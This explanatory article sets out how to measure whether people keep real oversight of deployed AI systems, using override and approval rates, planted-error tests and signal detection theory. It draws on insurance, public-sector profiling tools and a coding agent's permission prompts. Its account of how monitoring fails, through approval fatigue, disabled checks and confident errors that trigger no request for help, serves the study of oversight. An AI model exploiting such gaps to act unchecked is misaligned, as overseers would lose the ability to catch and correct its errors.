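# Measuring retained human oversight in operational AI systems: candidate metrics and their limits

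## What human oversight is and what a measure of it must capture

Human oversight of an AI system means people monitoring the system with the knowledge, authority and time to change what it does. For example, a radiologist re-reads a scan after software has marked a suspected bleed, an operator in a control centre watches over a fleet of driverless cars, or a claims handler approves or refuses a payment that a model proposed. Organisations rely on such people as a last safeguard, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require human oversight. The oversight that an organisation assigns to its staff may differ from what they can still do. Retained human oversight is the control that people actually exercise after an AI system has taken over tasks, and measuring it means finding out how far that control falls short of what was assigned.

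*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of an interdisciplinary seminar held at Schloss Dagstuhl in summer 2025, defines human oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks to reduce risk sufficiently. According to the report, its success depends on the overseer's knowledge of the situation, causal power over the system, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a fuller framework by many of the same researchers, defines the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In the least demanding form of oversight, a person takes over when the system fails. In a more ambitious form, she finds the system's errors and decides whether to override them. In the most ambitious form, person and system together do better than either alone. This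 requires her to leave correct outputs unchanged as well, because frequent intervention can itself do damage.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" for operational measures before or during a system's operation, and "oversight" for review afterwards or at the level of policy. Langer and colleagues also count intervention while the system runs as oversight, and that wider sense suits a study of reviewers, the people who check, approve, monitor or stop an AI system's actions. The narrower distinction can still affect how errors are counted. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end, which managers may document either as one system that includes the inspector or as a machine with a separate overseer. A faulty item that the inspector removes is a success of the whole system under the first description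 and an error of the machine under the second. Anyone comparing error rates between two sites needs to know which description each site used.

### Being present and being in control

A clear account of the difference between having a person in the loop and having human control came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, where governments and campaigners called for "meaningful human control" over the use of force without a settled definition of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start by observing that a person in the loop may control nothing that matters. She may influence one part of the process but not the part that matters more morally. She may lack the information or the options to do more than press a button when a light comes on. Or she may have the information and the means to act, but still misjudge what the machine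 can do.

A human can be present in an automated system without having meaningful control over it. In 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, with a human test driver on board. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that designating the driver as the responsible person would not have been enough to put the car under meaningful control. The driver would also have needed suitable training and a vehicle whose design made it feasible to act on that responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose the design rule that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. Offices also break this rule, though less visibly. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a human to tick a box, with no provision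 for her to exercise judgement.

An invented insurer will serve as a test case for the measures. Its AI system makes recommendations on 1,000 claims a day, 800 to pay and 200 to refuse. Two per cent of each group are wrong, so on an average day the system recommends paying 16 claims that the insurer should refuse and refusing 4 that it should pay. With 20 wrong recommendations and 980 correct ones, the AI's error rate before any review is 2%. A recommendation is wrong if it differs from the ground truth, which is the correct answer for a case, established independently of both the AI system and the reviewer. The example assumes the ground truth is known, but a real insurer would have to pay someone to establish it.

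Two reviewers, with six working hours each, are responsible for checking 1,000 recommended claim decisions before they reach customers. On the organisation chart they control all 1,000 decisions, but if they divide the claims between them and look at every one, they have 43 seconds for each. In that time a person can check a name against a policy number, but may not be able to tell whether a storm or ten years of neglect damaged a roof.

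### Approval, monitoring, and rules set in advance

Where an organisation places its people relative to the system's actions determines what it can later count.

When a person must approve each action, which practitioners call "human in the loop", the insurer pays or refuses a claim only after a reviewer agrees. The reviewer's decision is recorded in every case, so approvals and reversals are easy to count.

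Under monitoring with power to intervene ("human on the loop"), the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it. One working group at the Dagstuhl seminar sketched a remote operator who is responsible for many driverless vehicles and does other work until a vehicle escalates a problem. The vehicles make split-second decisions themselves. Records of this kind of oversight show few interventions, and an hour without one may mean that the operator watched and found nothing wrong, or that she was busy with something else.

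In the third arrangement, people set goals and limits beforehand and review results afterwards. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out many steps on their own, push organisations towards this arrangement. They imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each message, she loses the benefit she deployed the agent for. If she reviews only the overall pattern, she sees too little detail to protect particular commitments such as confidentiality. They propose a written agenda of rules, values and conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back. The research leader inspects the logs after each engagement and revises the agenda.

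Totals can be a coarse measure of the insurer's system. On an average day, 212 claims should be refused. The system correctly refuses 196 of them and wrongly pays the other 16. It also wrongly refuses 4 valid claims, which brings its total refusals to 200. A manager who somehow knew that the correct refusal rate was 21.2% might well be satisfied with the system's 20.0%, despite its 20 wrong decisions. The gap is only 1.2 percentage points because the wrong refusals partly cancel the wrong payments.

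### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give two necessary conditions for any of these arrangements to count as control in the full sense. They adapted these from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their own actions.

The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if those reasons, or the facts that bear on them, had been different. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature but not when only the humidity changes. A system can produce correct answers and still fail the test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, and so would have labelled a husky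 in snow a wolf. A claims model that refused claims by postcode could likewise agree with the ground truth for months, until the mix of claims changed.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may rightly hold her to account for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders answer for its use, and commanders who accept that they answer for it but overestimate the weapon. Nobody satisfies the condition in this case, because no one person has both kinds of understanding. The same could happen at the insurer if its developers knew that the model was weak on storm damage but trusted the reviewers to catch the mistakes, while the reviewers trusted the model.

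Neither condition comes with a unit of measurement, and more research alone would not supply one. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* plausibly treats tracking as a matter of degree, but measuring it would require a scale. Someone must first decide whose reasons count, which reasons are relevant, and how much responsiveness is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that these are choices about norms and that the answers depend on the setting: a care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. The counterfactual form adds a sampling problem, because a full test would cover cases that never occurred, and there is no agreed list of them.

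Kozlovski raises a further difficulty. Even when everyone agrees on the relevant reasons, those reasons may lack a common unit (there is no "Justone" for weighing the justice of two policies). They may also fail to settle the choice at all, as when someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. A milder version arises in claims offices, where two careful reviewers can disagree on a borderline claim without either being at fault. The ground truth against which a metric scores them is then partly a convention. For tracing, the missing quantity is how much a person must understand. Kozlovski notes that the framework deliberately leaves open whether they must know only how the system usually behaves or need expert knowledge of its inner logic.

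Later authors have not converged either. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review of the medical literature, found tracing among the conditions in 17 records and tracking in 12, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential. Researchers who want to quantify control therefore measure proxies for it. For example, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of how drivers interact with a partly automated car with questionnaires on how much control they feel they have. Such proxies can be informative as long as they are not mistaken for control itself.

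### Oversight as a chain

An organisation can, however, observe whether someone corrects a particular wrong output. For that to happen, the case must reach a person who notices the problem, judges it correctly, has the authority to act and acts in time, and the system must then carry out the correction. Gaube and colleagues cover largely the same requirements in five preconditions, three for monitoring and two for intervention. For monitoring, the information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, she must be able to act, and a workable action must exist. They include willingness in the ability to act, which matters because a reviewer may have a permission that she does not dare to use.

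Each of the usual metrics measures one or two links of this chain.

| Link | How it might break at the insurer | Metrics that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| The case reaches a person | The system pays small claims without showing them to anyone | Coverage: the share of actions that a person examines at all |
| The person notices the problem | The odd invoice is on page nine and she has 43 seconds | Review time; planted errors, known mistakes inserted into normal work |
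| She judges it rightly | She sees the invoice and takes it for genuine | Planted errors; tests of understanding |
| She has the authority to act | Only a team leader may reverse a refusal | Override rate: the share of recommendations that a reviewer rejects or changes |
| She acts in time | The payment leaves at noon and she reaches the case at three | Detection latency: the time from a harmful action until a responsible person learns of it |
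| The system complies | An overnight update restores the original decision | Stop and correction drills; measures of human influence on outcomes |

The links multiply. Write p₁ for the probability that a wrong recommendation reaches a person, p₂ for the probability that she notices the problem given that it reached her, and so on, each conditional on the links before it. Then

P(correction) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

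If each of the six links holds nine times in ten, the product is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so the office would still let through nearly half of the system's errors. An office with five perfect links and a stop button that does nothing would correct none. The probabilities must all refer to the same kind of error, since a reviewer who spots a wrong date may never spot a forged invoice, and we cannot simply multiply figures from different sets of cases. This is one difficulty with composite scores, which combine several separate measures into a single number.

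The same chain also operates over longer periods. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a radiologist corrects individual reports, while a clinical safety officer watches for drift in the software's performance that no single report would reveal. An operation may have strong oversight at one level and weak oversight at the other.

### Demand, capacity and the gap

How much oversight is enough? Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose vocabulary for the question. Their subject is the use of AI to do AI research, but the terms carry over. Oversight, for them, consists of understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. Oversight demand is how much of this the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to supply it, including expertise, staff hours and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight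 an operation needs and the oversight it gets:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Capacity does not appear in the formula because, as Chan and colleagues explain, it does not turn into oversight by itself. An organisation may forgo checks to save money or through negligence. The insurer's capacity includes twelve reviewer hours a day, but if the reviewers spend four of them answering the telephone, that leaves eight for claims.

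Automation can narrow or widen the gap. It may narrow it by freeing staff to check more, leaving logs that make the work easier to audit, and supplying tools that do some of the checking. A more capable system may also make fewer errors. But the system may also produce more work than people can review and mistakes that are harder to see. Meanwhile, the organisation may cut the staff who could have reviewed the work, and those who remain may lose their detailed knowledge of it. Suppose the insurer doubles its volume to 2,000 claims a day with the same error rate and the same two reviewers. Wrong recommendations rise to 40 a day, and the time per claim falls to under 22 seconds. The gap widens even if the reviewers are as skilled and diligent as before.

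The gap has no natural unit either. People weigh safety against cost and speed differently, so they will disagree about how much oversight a process needs. Chan and colleagues therefore track changes in demand rather than its absolute level. This is reasonable, because an insurer can often establish that its gap is growing long before it could defend any figure for the gap's size.

### Automation bias, and two reviewers

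Even when reviewers spend their hours reviewing, automation bias can reduce their capacity for oversight. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it warrants. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* states that people tend to accept passively what automated systems offer them. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance. The insurer's reviewer has a further reason to check less, because she would be right 98% of the time if she approved everything unread, so checking will usually seem to her a waste of effort. The bias weakens the second and third links of the chain, noticing and judging, and it leaves little trace because careful and reflexive approvals look the same in the log.

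Reversals don't prove that a reviewer is reading the files, though a manager may track them for that reason. Suppose one of the insurer's two reviewers, Reviewer A, catches 90% of wrong recommendations (her detection rate) and wrongly reverses 1% of correct ones (her false-alarm rate). In every 1,000 recommendations, she reverses on average 18 of the 20 wrong ones and 9.8 of the 980 correct ones, a total of 27.8 reversals and an override rate of 2.78%. Reviewer B reverses 2.78% of cases at random without reading the files, and the manager's report shows the same override rate for both.

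## Approval, override and intervention rates

The manager's report on Reviewers A and B comes from the activity log, the software's record of each case. In an approval arrangement like the insurer's, an entry usually includes the case number, the AI system's recommendation, the reviewer's decision, the time and sometimes a reason. Where people monitor a system that acts by itself, the log records their interruptions and takeovers instead. Dividing one count by another gives an approval rate, an override rate or an intervention rate. Most organisations use these figures first because the software has already collected the data and nobody has to find out which decisions were right.

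Offices have to decide what counts as an approval or an override. If a reviewer agrees to pay a claim but cuts the amount from £4,000 to £3,500, one office will log an override and another an approval. Offices may also calculate the rates over all recommendations or only over those a person opened. At the insurer, every recommendation gets a yes or no, so the approval rate is 100% minus the override rate.

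### How one rate can fit two very different reviewers

A reviewer's overrides consist of wrong recommendations that she caught and correct ones that she reversed by mistake. Let p be the AI's error rate, h the reviewer's detection rate and f her false-alarm rate. Out of n recommendations, pn are wrong, and she overrides a share h of them. The other (1 − p)n are correct, and she overrides a share f of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by n gives

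override rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

For Reviewer A this is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0278, or 2.78%. Reviewer B reverses cases at random, so her h and f are both 0.0278, and the formula gives 2.78% for any value of p. Every 1,000 recommendations contain 20 errors, of which Reviewer B catches about 0.6 and Reviewer A catches 18.

The log gives only the left side of this equation, the override rate. Even if the insurer knew that p was 2%, an override rate of 2.78% would be consistent with any detection rate from 0 to 100%, with the corresponding false-alarm rate falling from 2.84% to 0.80%.

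The override rate can also change when reviewers work exactly as before. Suppose an update cuts the AI's error rate from 2% to 0.5% and A's behaviour stays the same. Her override rate falls to 0.005 × 0.90 + 0.995 × 0.01, about 1.4%, and her manager may suspect that she has become complacent. The rate would also be about 1.4% if the AI had stayed the same and A's detection rate had fallen to 23%.

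| Per 1,000 recommendations | Wrong | Wrong ones caught | Correct ones reversed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 20 | 18 | 9.8 | 2.78% |
| Reviewer B | 20 | 0.6 | 27.2 | 2.78% |
| A after the AI improves | 5 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 1.4% |
| A after her attention lapses | 20 | 4.6 | 9.8 | 1.4% |

The identity implies that p × h cannot exceed the override rate, so h, the share of errors that reviewers catch, cannot exceed the override rate divided by p, the AI's error rate. If independent checks put the AI's error rate at 2% and the office overrides 0.5% of recommendations, its reviewers catch at most a quarter of the errors. A low override rate can therefore reveal weak oversight if someone has measured p, but a high rate does not prove that oversight is strong, as B shows.

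### Approvals and interruptions in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs software on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

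Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post, calls this approval fatigue. The company has a stake in that reading, since the August post announces an automated check that replaces most of the prompts. Anthropic also concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. That alone could explain the figure. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who rejected every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9%.

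Different error rates could by themselves explain why the same users reject plans more often than commands, so this contrast is not clear evidence that they approve commands out of habit. Users with A's detection rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 1% for both commands and plans would reject 3% of commands if about 2% were wrong, and 39% of plans if about 43% were wrong. A plan counts as "wrong" here if it merely differs from what the user wants, and a first proposal for a piece of software may well do so that often. Firmer evidence of habit comes from an experiment in which most of 1,053 paid testers approved a planted dangerous command.

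Many users have turned off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything on the machine. The share of users with standing rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In all, 62% had at some time bypassed the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

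The approval rate excludes commands that a standing rule allows, because they never produce a prompt. If an agent tries to run 1,000 commands, a rule allows 800 of them, and the user approves 194 of the other 200, the logged approval rate is 97%. In total, 994 commands ran, and the user saw at most 200 of the 1,000 attempted.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how users' supervision of AI agents varies with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users give the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from about 5% of the agent's work steps to about 9%.

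Growing carelessness would explain why experienced users let the agent act without approval more often, but not why they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic attributes both to a shift in strategy. New users approve each action, so they have little need to interrupt, whereas experienced users monitor the agent as it runs and step in when something goes wrong. Approving fewer actions therefore does not necessarily mean that users have less control.

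This is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. Anthropic notes in the study, which The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that the product asks for approval by default, so some users may take a while to change the settings to suit them. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than people who gave up after ten. The two rates also have different denominators. If experienced users set longer tasks, they have more time to interrupt each work step, and 9% of long steps could mean fewer interruptions per hour than 5% of short ones.

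Not every interruption corrects a mistake. In the breakdown The Decoder reproduces, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive in 17%, and because they already had enough help to carry on alone in 7%. The agent also pauses itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. An organisation that logged both kinds of pause as "interventions" would wrongly count the agent's questions as evidence that its staff were vigilant.

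The product has changed since Anthropic gathered these data. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode a classifier screens the agent's actions, and manual approval resumes only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in one session. An approval rate from these sessions would cover a much smaller and less typical set of actions, so plotting it in the same series as the earlier 97% would be misleading.

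### Override rates in public services

Reviewers in public services have often overridden automated results just as rarely, and researchers have been able to ask them why. In 2014 Poland introduced a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Job centre counsellors could change the profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) cites 2015 ministry data showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports a correction rate below 4%.

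Staff at Polish job centres accepted some 99% of a profiling system's results, yet in an official evaluation 44% of local centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. Counsellors who changed a profile had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. Lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors also contributed to the low rate of changes, according to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making.

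The count also missed much of the influence that counsellors did have. They asked the unemployed person the questions and then picked from preset answers that often did not fit. No answer covered homelessness, for instance, so a counsellor might record it as "too much competition" or as a lack of job-seeking skills. If a counsellor steers the answers towards the profile she has in mind, the log shows perfect agreement with the computer. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, describe such workarounds among staff who were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it openly. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, attributes the willingness to override to policy, organisation, professional norms and technology, which means the override rate partly measured the workplace.

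The share of accepted profiles that were wrong cannot be calculated, because nobody had defined a correct profile. This means p in the identity had no value. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur established from ministry documents that officials tuned the formula to put 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the others, and later shifted the split to 70% and 15%. The officials did not estimate anyone's chances of finding work. The government withdrew the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

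Spain uses VioGén, which scores the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again. Writers on the system often say that police officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) traces this figure to a 2014 study. The auditing company Eticas gives it in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, and officials gave it to The New York Times for a 2024 article that The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). All three sources may be repeating the same old count. AlgorithmWatch describes officers as able to raise the score. If they could not also lower it, the 95% would include any cases in which an officer thought the score was too high but could not change it.

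Some of the scores that officers accepted were followed by further harm or death. Interior ministry figures in The Star show that 8% of women scored at negligible risk and 14% of those scored at low risk reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed, 55 of the victims had received one of those two scores. Some harm will follow low scores even when they are well founded, because a low score only means that harm is unlikely, so these cases are not necessarily ones in which an officer should have overridden the score. To identify failures of oversight, an investigator would have to review each file to establish what the officer could have known at the time.

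The 95% figure predates the protocol that Spain adopted in January 2025 through the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). The new model abolished the "no appreciable risk" level, as El Periódico de Ceuta reported in *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. Officers now work with a different scale and algorithm, so they may override ratings more or less often than before. Madrid's regional government has asked for a review of the questionnaires because three of the last four women killed there since October 2025 had a low-risk rating. That count covers only women who were killed and leaves out the low-rated women who came to no harm.

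Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or become violent. About a hundred staff called validators decide whether the computed level fits the information their colleagues entered. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes an official's estimate that validators and the algorithm agree "in 95% of cases, if not more". That estimate seems at odds with a remark by Gemma Galdon Clavell, the head of Eticas. *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024) quotes her as saying that no measurement exists of how staff handle the algorithm's suggestions.

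An exact agreement rate would still cover only prisoners with an assessment. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025, so the 95% figure, like Spain's, describes an earlier version. Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied the tool, notes that it has been in use for about 15 years and that the EU's AI Act now classes it as high-risk.

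### Disengagements and calls for help

Companies that test driverless cars count disengagements, the times when the automated system hands over control or the safety driver takes it. In the mid-2010s, California began requiring companies testing on its roads to report disengagements, and journalists soon ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. The count has the same two components as the insurer's overrides. A driver may have taken over to prevent a real mistake or one the car was not going to make. The count also omits mistakes the driver failed to notice.

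Two companies could each drive 100,000 miles and report very different disengagement rates. The first tests in a crowded city centre, tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, and logs 50 disengagements, or one per 2,000 miles. The second tests on quiet suburban roads, tells its drivers to wait, and logs five, or one per 20,000 miles. These figures don't show that the second company's car is ten times better or that its drivers are ten times less active, because the roads and the instructions also differed.

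Once a company removes the safety driver, no one is in the driver's seat to disengage the system. Staff in a control room may still provide remote assistance when a car requests help with, say, getting round a blocked lane. Counting their responses measures how often the cars request help. A car that misreads a scene with full confidence sends no request, so the mistake doesn't appear in the log. Requests may fall because the cars have improved, because engineers have raised the threshold for requesting help, or because the fleet has moved to easier streets. The log is more useful if it separates the cars' requests from interventions that operators started themselves, and records the miles driven, road type and software version for each.

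### Checking decisions against ground truth

A better variant of the override rate also measures who was right. The office gives an assessor the overrides and a random sample of approvals from the same period, without showing the AI's recommendations or the reviewer's decisions. The sample is essential because every error the reviewer missed is among the approvals. Checking the overrides alone would show that 65% of A's and only 2% of B's were justified, but not how many errors either reviewer let through. It would also be misleading over time, because only 31% of A's overrides would be justified after the update that cut the AI's error rate to 0.5%, even though she had not changed.

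Suppose that all the insurer's reviewers worked like A. In 50 working days they would handle 50,000 recommendations and override about 1,390. The assessor checks all of these and finds 900 justified and 490 mistaken. From the 48,610 approvals she draws 2,000 at random and finds four errors. Scaled up, 4 ÷ 2,000 × 48,610 gives about 97 missed errors, which leaves 48,513 correct approvals. The estimates are then

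detection rate ≈ 900 ÷ (900 + 97) ≈ 90%

false-alarm rate ≈ 490 ÷ (490 + 48,513) ≈ 1%

With only four errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from roughly 78% to 97%. The sample is still large enough to distinguish A from B, since an office staffed entirely by Bs would show about 40 errors. The 3,390 independent assessments would take nearly 1,700 hours at half an hour each, about a year's work for one person. An office can avoid much of this work by sampling the overrides as well.

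Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. These figures come closer to measuring oversight than the 97% does, because they concern what users let through. But Anthropic drew the sessions from a pool that its safety systems had already flagged, so neither percentage applies to ordinary use. The model's grades are also not strictly ground truth, and users may have chosen manual approval for their riskier work.

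### Outcomes that nobody observes

An investigator can check whether a storm damaged a roof, whatever the insurer decided about the claim. If the insurer saves money by treating appeals as its ground truth instead, it will miss some wrongful refusals, because some people with valid claims never appeal. In other fields, the decision itself can prevent anyone from finding out the correct answer. If the authorities refuse to release a prisoner, no one will learn whether he would have reoffended. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because the data contain outcomes only for some cases, and the decisions under study determine which ones.

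According to Eticas, the only official study of reoffending that gives detailed figures on the RisCanvi risk tool followed 410 prisoners who had received a temporary release in 2010. The study could not check the ratings of prisoners who were not released. Even for the released prisoners, commentators disagree about the results. Eticas writes that 42.7% of the prisoners rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. AlgorithmWatch, apparently describing the same data, gives a specificity of 57%, which means that 43% of the prisoners who did not reoffend had been rated medium or high risk. AlgorithmWatch also cites an outside researcher who found that 82% of the predictions of reoffending were wrong. The most likely explanation is that Eticas mistook the share of non-reoffenders who were rated medium or high risk for the share of prisoners with those ratings who did not reoffend.

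Overrides are the difficult cases for a measure of oversight. Suppose that RisCanvi rates 50 prisoners low risk, a validator raises the rating, and all 50 are refused release. She was mostly right if 40 of them would have reoffended and mostly wrong if only two would have, but nobody can observe which because they were not released. The validator singled out these 50, perhaps because of something she noticed in an interview that is not in the file. An analyst who assumes that they resemble released prisoners with the same computed score therefore ignores the judgement that the analysis was meant to measure.

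Intervention can also change the outcome, which makes its value hard to measure. If nothing happens after an officer raises a woman's VioGén score and the police guard her house, the decision may look like a false alarm even if the protection worked, because the record is the same as when protection wasn't needed.

Partial remedies exist. When cases go to reviewers at random, a lenient reviewer's approvals show what happens to some people a stricter reviewer would have refused. A lender can grant a few small loans at random to applicants it would normally turn down and see who repays, but it would be unethical for a parole board to release violent offenders this way. Experts can review old cases again, which gives a second opinion but doesn't show what would have happened under a different decision. Engineers can replay a disengagement in simulation if they trust the simulator.

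Without such help, an analyst can calculate a range. Suppose the validator left another group of low ratings unchanged, and 30 of those prisoners reoffended after release. A low rating counts as wrong if the prisoner reoffends or would have done so if released. The validator caught none of 30 wrong ratings if none of the 50 prisoners refused release would have reoffended, and 50 of 80 if all of them would have. Her detection rate is therefore between 0 and 63%, and a longer log of the same kind would not narrow the range.

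## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

To measure a reviewer's detection rate, someone has to know which of her cases were wrong. For the prisoners refused release, nobody knew which refusals were wrong. A tester can avoid this problem by planting known mistakes in the reviewer's normal work.

### Planting an error, step by step

A tester at the insurer first collects real mistakes the AI system has made from appeals, complaints and past audits. The system might have accepted an invoice from a builder that does not exist, or approved a storm claim for a roof that had leaked for years. The tester rebuilds each mistake in a new file and attaches the recommendation the system would plausibly make. A colleague then confirms that the recommendation is wrong and that the file contains enough evidence to show it, because approving the claim without that evidence would not be a failure by the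 reviewer.

Some errors are much harder to spot than others, so *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, grades its errors as subtle, clear or blatant. It spreads twelve errors over three copies of each paper, to keep each copy close to a typical paper, and leaves a fourth copy unaltered to see how often the systems object to sound work. An office that skips the grading can more or less choose its result by changing the mix of errors. If reviewers catch 90% of blatant errors and 20% of subtle ones, a test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 55%, and a test with mostly blatant errors gives a rate close to 90%.

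The planted files enter the ordinary queue at ordinary times. Reviewers should know that the office runs such tests but not when, and a file's number, layout or wording should not reveal that it is planted. The office records whether the reviewer approved the recommendation, how long she took and which problem she named. The named problem matters because a reviewer who objects to almost everything will reverse a planted recommendation even if she hasn't found the error. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve AI models on checking hardware designs for bugs. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

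The payment system must recognise a planted claim and withhold the money whatever the reviewer decides. Inventing the claimant is safest, because a real one might wait longer for her money if her file were used as a test. In a control room, a fake alarm could draw an operator away from a real one, so a simulator may be the only acceptable place to test. Once the reviewer has decided, the office tells her the file was a test and excludes it from her override rate.

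Suppose Reviewer A receives 40 planted errors and reverses 36. Over the same weeks, an assessor independently confirms that 300 of her other recommendations were correct, and she reversed three of those. Then

detection rate = 36 ÷ 40 = 90%

false-alarm rate = 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

A test of whether reviewers catch errors needs correct cases as much as planted errors. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) examines an automated score used to withhold doubtful answers to database questions. The researchers planted errors in correct answers, but about a third to two-fifths of those answers had already been withheld before the errors were added. Counting every withheld answer as a catch would have overstated how many errors the score detected.

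A tester can also check whether reviewers correct a machine less readily than a person. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with the same deliberately wrong score, randomly labelled as a human's or an AI's. Only the label differed between the groups, so any difference in how far the experts corrected the score must come from the label or from chance. One of the researchers, quoted in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), said that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

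### Sensitivity and the response criterion

A reviewer can raise her detection rate by reversing more recommendations. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates this readiness to reject from the ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

Signal detection theory assumes that every file leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, because some frauds look tidy and some honest claims look odd. The standard version of the theory represents each group by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The reviewer reverses a recommendation when her suspicion exceeds a threshold. The response criterion, c, is the position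 of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means she leans towards approving recommendations, and a negative c means she leans towards reversing them.

Both quantities follow from the detection rate h and the false-alarm rate f:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. 90% of the curve lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above its centre, so z(0.90) is 1.28. Only 1% lies below a point 2.33 standard deviations under the centre, so z(0.01) is −2.33. For Reviewer A, d′ is 1.28 + 2.33 = 3.61, and c is −½ × (1.28 − 2.33), or about 0.52. Reviewer B reverses files at random, so her detection and false-alarm rates are equal and her d′ is zero.

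Now suppose that A's sensitivity stays at 3.61 while her threshold moves. The table applies the insurer's error rate of 2%.

| | c | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A as she is | 0.52 | 90% | 1.0% | 98.8% |
| A grows warier | 0.00 | 96% | 3.6% | 96.4% |
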